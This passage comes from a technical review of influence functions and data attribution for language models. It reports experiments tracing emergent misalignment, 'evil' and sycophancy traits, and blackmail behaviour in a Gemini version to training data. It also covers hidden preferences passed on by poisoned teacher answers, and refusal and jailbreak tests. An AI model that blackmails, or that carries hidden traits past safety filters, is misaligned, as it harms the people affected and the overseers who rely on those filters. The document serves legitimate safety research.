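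In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints (copies of the weights during training) and grouped them into three segments. They fitted EK-FAC and computed training gradients at each checkpoint, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A version that averages the weights within each segment takes three times as much computation as the influence function.

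They tested it on models of up to 120 million parameters by retraining on random subsets of the data. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE predicted the outcomes better than the other methods on every task. Its advantage was clearest in the two situations that influence functions handle badly:

- **Short training.** They trained networks for only three epochs on data with some corrupted labels or values. Influence functions did worse here than TracIn, a simple method that adds up gradient dot products over several checkpoints, and SOURCE did best.
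- **Two stages.** They trained image classifiers on one set of images and then on another, such as digits rotated by a different angle, and asked how the first set affected the final model. SOURCE with one training run usually beat the other methods even when those averaged their scores over ten.

The two-stage test most closely resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but both of its stages taught the same task. A language model's pretraining and fine-tuning differ much more in size and content, and it would be a much cruder approximation to divide a whole pretraining run into a few long segments and treat the gradients as constant within each.

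### Differentiating exactly

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) showed how to compute the derivative exactly without storing every step. The method starts with the gradient of the behaviour at the final weights and works backwards through the run. At each step, it records how much each example in the batch contributed, then computes the gradient with respect to the weights before that step. The REPLAY algorithm keeps only a few saved states and recomputes the others as needed.

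Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the losses on test examples with their method's predictions. For a ResNet-9 image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods, EK-FAC and a random-projection method called TRAK. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instruction data, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.

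These numbers understate how good EK-FAC is for many purposes. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so the task was to predict the outcome of one particular run. Most of the retraining tests described earlier averaged over several runs, which removes effects that depend on the order of the data. EK-FAC has no information about that order, so it could predict the average effect well and still do badly here. But someone who wants to know why a particular model behaves as it does needs the answer for the run that produced it, and MAGIC predicts that far better. EK-FAC's predictions were also wrong by at least an order of magnitude in absolute size. The 2023 study read EK-FAC's scores as actual changes in log-probability, and this error is a reason for caution about doing so.

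MAGIC is still a linear estimate, and its accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent. In the two-weight example above, it would give a score of zero if training had converged, because slightly reducing the training example's contribution to the loss leads to the same final weights.

For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one query on the image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one GPU and was 20 to 100 times faster than EK-FAC or TRAK. For 256 queries, it would take as much compute as 768 to 1,280 training runs, while the compute for the other two would hardly change. MAGIC also needs smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights have predictable effects. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth and need adjusting first. Starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred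 steps is often enough, so the method suits fine-tuning. Using it on the pretraining of a large model would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

### Which bad advice makes a model bad?

Fine-tuning can have effects that are hard to predict from the data. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code or give wrong medical advice often start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to find out whether some bad examples contribute more to it than others.

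They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Another model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. For the query, they sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was above or below the question's average. This weighting largely cancels out anything that good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English.

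For each method of choosing training examples, they then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful text without using the fine-tuned model.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Highest EK-FAC influence | about 40% |
| Lowest EK-FAC influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | little change |
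| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence ranking was informative over its whole range. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

However, the method did little to repair the model. A random 5 per cent of the data, about 300 examples, made the model as misaligned as the full set did, so removing the most influential fifth still leaves enough data to cause misalignment. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, so part of the effect may be that those examples teach everything less effectively.

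Simpler methods did fairly well. Cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores curvature, was only slightly worse than EK-FAC and much faster. When half of the training examples were good advice, WildGuard picked out the bad half almost perfectly and changed the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC did. Influence scores are most useful when all the examples look equally bad.

The ranking also depends on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than with its own. Paulo and colleagues could not find out what makes an example influential. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing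 examples for those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

### Asking about a trait instead of an answer

A model's answer contains more than the trait a researcher cares about. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the training examples by topic, and the topics that most influenced this answer included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

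Their solution is to replace the log-probability of the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. If $\mathbf{a}_\ell(x)$ is the vector of activations in layer $\ell$ for a text $x$, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction that represents a trait such as "evil", the behaviour becomes

$$f_{\mathbf{v}}(x)=\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}_\ell(x).$$

The rest of the influence formula, including EK-FAC, stays the same. For the revenge answer, the top topics were now slavery, conspiracy theories, crime and the apocalypse, and they came mostly from the misaligned half of the data. Kowal and colleagues report that the top topic's score was nearly 2,000 times as high as the top score from the ordinary method. That comparison means little, because the two scores measure changes in different quantities.

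Retraining gives better evidence. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the "evil" trait more on all four datasets when the examples were scored with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. The results for Llama and for sycophancy were largely consistent with this. Training on only the highest-scoring examples had the opposite effect. For example, the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and a selected subset produced a score about ten times as high.

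They also tried a much faster method, the vector filter, which measures how strongly each training example activates the direction $\mathbf{v}$. It needs no gradients and scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the maths errors, because a wrong sum doesn't look evil even if training on it makes the model worse.

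On ordinary data, the vector filter, which needs no gradients, worked best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset with a small share of toxic text. Training on the full dataset raised the model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5 per cent of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. This is a weak test of safety because there was little harm to remove, but it gives no reason to compute gradients when a trait is visible in the text.

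Concept Influence requires someone to name the trait and find a direction for it in advance. Paulo and colleagues' approach of weighting good answers against bad ones removes generic content without such a direction. It would be useful to compare the two approaches on the same data.

### Traits that no single example shows

The hardest cases come from distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. The student can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits even after developers delete every answer that visibly shows them. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026) traced two such traits in a version of Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed these traits, but dropping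 the prompts and their answers from training did not.

This matters because influence functions usually estimate the effect of dropping an example. If thousands of other answers carry the same faint signal, dropping a few changes little, but replacing them with answers from a different teacher may push the model the other way. Influence functions can also estimate the effect of a replacement, by subtracting the old answer's score from the new one's.

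Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, tested attribution on a controlled version of the problem. The datasets contain ordinary answers from a teacher with a hidden preference and answers from a teacher without one. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the hidden trait without a prior description of it. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, reports that the teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK, and that GradDiff labelled the four datasets as US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling.

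The summary also gives results for replacing 1 per cent of the poisoned answers with clean ones. The student mentioned the favoured subject 63 per cent of the time before any replacement.

| How the answers were chosen | Mention rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model acting as judge | 54% |
| By MAGIC | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, a new variant of MAGIC | 31% |

If these figures are right, attribution can find a signal that someone reading the text would mostly miss. The test is easy, though, because it pairs every poisoned answer with a clean version, which a developer would not normally have. According to Barlark, the researchers call the task unrealistically favourable and say the methods take a lot of compute to run.

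Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher and trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated how far training on each number would push the model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained the original model again on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the loss, which was enough to change its favourite animal.

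The result is preliminary, and Long and Paulo don't know why it works. It suggests that the irrelevant-looking sequences that Grosse and colleagues set aside as spurious may sometimes have had a real effect. A person can learn only so much from reading the top-ranked examples, since here they are just numbers. The list is also of little use for another model, because it changes with the random seed and the order of the data.

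## Do the texts ranked as influential really produce the behaviour?

A top-ranked text may have had no effect on the model's answer even if it is about the same subject, and the experiments with random numbers suggest that an irrelevant-looking text can have a real effect. To find out whether the top-ranked texts produce a behaviour, researchers have to remove or change them, train again and measure the effect on the behaviour. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that two training runs on the same data give different models. It therefore helps to remove many texts at once and to compare the result with removing an equally large random set.

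Influence functions do well in such tests on grammar in small models. The evidence is weaker for facts and reasoning, and mostly discouraging for fine-tuning.

### Hiding a pattern in the corpus

In *Under the Influence*, Johannes Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen asked whether influence scores can find text known to have taught a model a behaviour. They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that have a certain property. If only the first model shows the behaviour, it presumably learned it from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences near the top.

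The experiments used four patterns of English grammar and GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows results for training on 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that contain the pattern, for the best of three influence methods.

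| Pattern | Grammatical and ungrammatical example | Accuracy with the pattern in training | Accuracy without it | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
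| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |

The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence minus their influence on the ungrammatical one. For reflexives and for words that need a negative, ranking by influence on the grammatical sentence alone worked much less well. This supports the earlier suggestion to compare an answer that refuses shutdown with a similarly worded one that consents. But people who study a model's answers seldom have such a closely matched alternative, so the method may do worse in ordinary use.

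Keyword search found the sentences with reflexives perfectly. The test sentences for reflexives differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one keyword score from the other picks out sentences that contain the right pronoun. Keyword search matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

K-FAC was the most precise of the three influence methods on all four patterns, but TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did slightly better on facts. Comparing gradients without curvature correction was consistently the worst method.

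The researchers counted a test item only if the full model got it right and the other model got it wrong. They admit this criterion is loose. If both models guessed independently, a quarter of the items would qualify by chance. This is a particular concern for questions, where even the full model was right only 58.7 per cent of the time. They also trained each model only once.

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the pattern were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both require a pronoun that matches "the boy". Such sentences count as mistakes in the precision figures, but they may have affected the model's behaviour.

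### Removing sentences that only help indirectly

William Dai and colleagues at Yale tested this by removing influential sentences and retraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, they trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting values. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank every training sentence by how much it strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences. They then selected the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus.

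They then retrained each model without these 60,000 sentences, using the same starting values and the same order for the remaining text. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words. They tested the models on sentence pairs not used to compute the ranking.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that keyword search ranked highest. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 points on other patterns.

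For the five patterns that were common enough, the researchers also tried removing 60,000 random sentences that contain the pattern. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences that don't contain it. The comparison is uneven because it sets the top-ranked sentences against random ones and leaves many direct examples in the corpus. But it shows that a method can find text that matters even if little of that text contains the pattern, so precision in the top ten underestimates how good a ranking is.

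Shared vocabulary explains little of the effect. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did, but much more grammatical structure. They met the structural conditions for a pattern at a median of 4.7 times the rate for random sentences.

This is the clearest evidence that EK-FAC scores can identify pretraining text that affects a model's behaviour, though it has some weaknesses:

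- The largest losses were mostly on patterns the models had barely learned. On one of them, accuracy was only 31 per cent before anything was removed.
- The test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used for the ranking, so the retrained models may have lost a preference for certain templates rather than some knowledge of grammar.
- Nobody checked by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

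The experiment also required training 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours even though the models were small. A similar test on a model with billions of parameters would take far more compute.

### Facts are harder to trace

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and considered the 3,221 facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common.

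The full model knew roughly 660 of the facts. The retrained model failed on only 261 of these, so it still knew about 60 per cent of them even though the text that seemed to teach them had been removed from its training data. The filter may have missed some wordings, or the models may have guessed from related facts and common answers. Either way, it is hard to say which sentences an attribution method should find.

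For the 261 facts that the retrained model failed on, the best precision was 26 per cent. On the team's other corpus, where only 52 facts qualified, it was 35 per cent. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two entities and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some of the single-entity sentences may be correct, because the filter also removed many sentences of that kind. The precision figures count the removed single-entity sentences as mistakes, even though they were part of the text whose removal made the model fail.

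Another 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." (this group overlaps with the others). The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which favours very short texts. To see why, suppose that each token in a sentence contributes a gradient of length 1, that these gradients are all at right angles, and that only one of them points in the same direction as the query's. A sentence of $T$ tokens then has a total gradient of length $\sqrt{T}$, and its score after scaling is

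$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

A four-token fragment scores 0.5 and a 64-token sentence scores 0.125, although each contains one equally useful token. Without scaling, both would score 1, but the ranking would then favour long texts instead of short ones.

### Stating a fact and making an answer more likely

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with keyword search on 5,415 facts. They measured how highly each method ranked a text that states the fact, using the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when such a text comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on. They also measured how much the top-ranked texts affected the model, by taking one further training step on each of the top ten and averaging the change in the probability of the correct answer.

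| Collection and method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, keyword search | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact | not applicable | +0.52% |
| Whole pretraining corpus, keyword search | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Whole pretraining corpus, TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

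Keyword search did better in the first comparison, but in the second, TrackStar's texts had more than twice the effect of those found by keyword search. They even had a larger effect than sentences that do state the fact.

Chang and colleagues respond to the poor result on the first test by arguing that a text can influence an answer without stating it. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was about a professor with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Many other passages just mention the answer, which makes the model more likely to produce that word in general.

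Some results had no such explanation. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and video games. Chang and colleagues suspect that such errors can arise when many small similarities between the query and a long or repetitive passage add up.

The second test also gives gradient methods an advantage. A small training step changes the log-probability of an answer by roughly the inner product of the text's gradient and the answer's gradient, adjusted by the optimiser. TrackStar's score is very similar. The test therefore shows that the calculation works for one more training step on the finished model, but not which texts originally taught the model the fact. Further training on a sentence that taught it well may have little effect. The Yale experiment retrained models from scratch, so it is better evidence about what they learned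 from.

Finding the texts that influence a model and finding the texts that state a fact may become more similar goals as models improve. TrackStar gave higher ranks to texts that state the fact when the model was larger or further into training. Keyword search is still better at finding a source for a fact, though, and it takes less compute.

### A negative result from fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on datasets containing several known groups of examples. Given a new example from one group, a method had to rank training examples from the same group highest. They compared influence functions with a much simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce activations inside the model similar to those of the new example.

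The table shows how often the top-ranked example came from the right group for Llama 2.

| Training data | LiSSA | Similar activations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| Sentences expressing five emotions | 27.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten ways of transforming a sentence | 15.0% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 100% |
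| Harmful answers triggered by any of five phrases | 42.6% | 100% |

In one case, LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression as influential when the query was a request for help with insider trading. DataInf, another influence method, did little better overall, and a gradient dot product usually did about as well as LiSSA.

The objection that a text can shape an answer without resembling it applies here too, because the researchers assumed the most influential examples would come from the same group. But they also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by influence produced worse models than those chosen by similar activations, so at least some of the failure is real.

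It isn't clear how far this applies to EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not test. They also used unscaled gradients, which can do very badly by themselves. When Chang and colleagues searched the whole pretraining corpus, scaling the gradients raised the mean reciprocal rank of a simpler version of TrackStar from 0.003 to 0.252.

Li and colleagues suggest three causes of the failure. Two, discussed in earlier sections, are errors in the inverse curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. The third, which they consider more fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Their evidence is that fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless or harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with most harmful requests.

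The influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour, so two changes of equal size can have very different effects if they point in different directions. The argument is true of the distance, but because influence also depends on direction, it doesn't show a flaw in the definition of influence.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* and found that deleting influential fine-tuning examples often had little effect. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behaviour. They then deleted the top or bottom 2.5 per cent, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses as either refusals or attempts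 to answer.

Deleting the examples ranked as influential, or giving them extra weight, had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Trying other weights did not help. But rewriting the same examples changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, and by substantially more than rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table shows the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher is better. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.841. The influential examples here are those that scored highest for encouraging refusal.

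| Change to the training examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the influential examples did slightly less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model less safe instead of safer. Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of these two changes, so this is a serious failure. Rewriting the examples did work, but that shows that the ranking finds prompts where a different answer would teach the model a lot.

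Even then, most of the effect sometimes came from the rewriting rather than the choice of examples. On a test with prompts designed to get around safety training, rewriting influential answers to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, but rewriting random answers lowered it almost as far, to 0.346. Rewriting influential answers to refuse also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

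Deletion has so little effect possibly because other examples teach the same behaviour. The model may also have learned much of it before fine-tuning. The distillation experiments with Gemini suggest the same.

Another possible reason is that training continues after the data changes. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found that influence fades over training time even when training is deterministic, because the parameters of the original and changed runs drift apart. They concluded that influence functions have limited power to predict the results of retraining. But they could correct a model's wrong predictions by taking a few fine-tuning steps on the influential examples. This suggests that the scores are more reliable for small, immediate changes than for a whole training run.

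### Can influence functions explain how a circuit forms?

Grosse et al. (2023) warned that influence functions cannot capture the formation of circuits, which are groups of network components that together carry out a recognisable computation. Influence functions are based on small changes around one set of weights, but a circuit may appear quite suddenly during training.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) tested influence functions on induction heads, which are among the best-understood parts of a language model. An induction head is a unit in an attention layer that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely to come next. The paper studied four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when these heads appear. It applied EK-FAC to the head's own weights and measured influence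 on how well the head continues repeated patterns, instead of on the log-probability of an answer.

They then repeated the training with changes to at most 10 per cent of the samples. Leaving out the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Making the same changes to random samples had hardly any effect.

The most influential samples were often repetitive LaTeX, XML or code, and some were repeated meaningless strings. Computer-generated text with similar patterns also strengthened the heads, by about 10 to 16 per cent across the four models.

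These results address part of the warning. Researchers can use influence functions to find text that speeds up the formation of a circuit, at least if they already know what the circuit does and when it forms. Influence functions do not show which text is necessary for the circuit to form. Chen and colleagues call the influential samples "necessary", but the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or duplicated those samples. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples.

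The scores also don't explain why the heads appear suddenly. Influential samples were spread evenly over training, and samples from well before or after the jump worked about as well as those from during it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads develop through steady accumulation across the training data as a whole. They didn't test the case behind the original warning, in which someone has only the finished model and wants to know how it acquired a circuit long ago.

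### Pooling the scores by topic

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) consider scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support an ability. They used TrackStar to score 5.7 million documents from the training data of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, then averaged the scores within 576 groups. Each group combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, so one group held questions and answers about social life.

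The groups that helped with SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were very different from those that helped with a test of scientific reasoning and two tests of knowledge. The correlation between SocialIQA and each of the other three tests was at most 0.22. Documentation and technical topics helped most with those three, while literature and social life helped only with SocialIQA.

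The researchers suggest that social reasoning draws on complex literary and narrative text. But the group with by far the highest SocialIQA score combined literature with the customer support format, and creative writing scored close to neutral. Averaging over a group reduces the noise from individual documents, but the group's score can still be hard to interpret.

One test of the influence scores used unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget selected documents and takes much less compute than retraining without them. Within each topic, the test compared forgetting the most influential documents with forgetting random ones. For SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents clearly lowered accuracy more. The effect was weak for scientific knowledge and absent for knowledge of the social sciences. For scientific reasoning, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less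 damage than forgetting random ones.

Matlin and colleagues describe this as partial validation, which is fair for SocialIQA but generous for the rest. The comparison also stays within a topic, so it tests the document-level rankings, which they consider unreliable, rather than the averages they recommend. A better test of the averages would compare the effects of unlearning whole topics that score high with unlearning ones that score low. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining, because unlearning a document can damage abilities that the model did not learn from it.

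### Known failures

The table lists the main failures that experiments have found, including some from earlier sections.

| Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scores do not predict the result of deleting one example and retraining from scratch | Bae and colleagues found correlations near zero, although retraining noise may explain part of this |
| Predictions become less accurate as training continues | Schioppa and colleagues found that influence fades even in deterministic training |
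| Deleting or upweighting influential fine-tuning examples may have no effect or the wrong one | Luo and colleagues found weak, inconsistent effects in four language models |
| Adding up scores misjudges groups of similar examples | Heo and colleagues found rank correlations close to zero in their harder tests |
| Top-ranked texts often do not state the fact they support | In *Under the Influence*, only 19% of K-FAC's top results for Wikipedia facts mentioned both entities |
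| Scaling gradients favours very short texts, and not scaling them favours long ones | *Under the Influence* found many verbless fragments, and Chang and colleagues found long, irrelevant passages |
| Some influence methods miss rare harmful examples in fine-tuning data | Li and colleagues found that LiSSA ranked a harmful example first only 0.3% of the time when 8% of the data was harmful |
| A low score does not rule out memorisation | Grosse and colleagues found that even an exact copy of the opening of *Anna Karenina* had a very low score |
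| Influential text may change when a circuit forms but not whether it forms | Chen and colleagues found that induction heads reached similar strength with or without it |
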